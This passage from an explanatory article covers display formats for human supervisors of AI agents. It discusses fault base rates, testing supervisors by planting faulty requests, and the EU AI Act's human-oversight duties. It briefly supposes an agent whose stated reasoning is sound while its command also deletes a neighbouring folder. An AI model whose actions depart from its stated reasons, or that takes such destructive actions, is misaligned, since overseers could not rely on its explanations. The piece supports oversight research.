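| They still help when faults are rare | A guess, because a third of the reasoning in that experiment was faulty |
| They help experts with long, technical reasoning | A guess |
| Dangerous actions show up as errors in the reasoning | Doubtful, because an agent's stated reasons can be sound and still not explain its action |

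The value of a display format depends heavily on how common faults are. On hard verbal puzzles, people accepted wrong reasoning about 20 percentage points less often with graphs. If that held for 1,000 actions with ten faults, a supervisor would catch two more faults. If graphs also raised false alarms by one percentage point, she would wrongly flag about ten more actions. The experiment could easily have missed a one-point increase.

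Testing at a realistic rate of faulty cases takes a long time in a laboratory. The team needs 290 judgements of faulty cases for each format. If 1% of the cases were faulty, that would require 29,000 judgements per format, or about 240 hours at 30 seconds each. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding their test cases in work that the radiologists were already doing. A team could plant faulty requests among real ones for several months, show half of the requests with a graph and half with well-organised text, and block the planted ones from running. When a supervisor rejected a planted request, the software would tell her that it was a test.

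Some of the planted faults should be errors in reasoning, such as agent C concluding that nothing uses a file because nothing used it last month. Others should pair sound reasoning with an action that does not match it, such as a command that also deletes a neighbouring folder. If graphs helped supervisors catch only the reasoning errors, they would be useful for examining an agent's argument but could not be the main safeguard against dangerous actions.

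### What the EU AI Act asks of a display

Companies that sell or use high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to make these judgements under a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

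Article 14 does not specify a display format, so a table, a set of icons or a graph could meet the requirement, but none does so automatically. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it, so evidence from a very different setting may not be enough to show that a display works.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A notice on the screen is probably not enough to prevent over-reliance, because training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in earlier experiments, and knowing that a search matters does not stop people from missing rare targets. A provider that wants oversight to work would do better to measure how many planted faults people catch.

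The duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that fixes a login bug probably would not.
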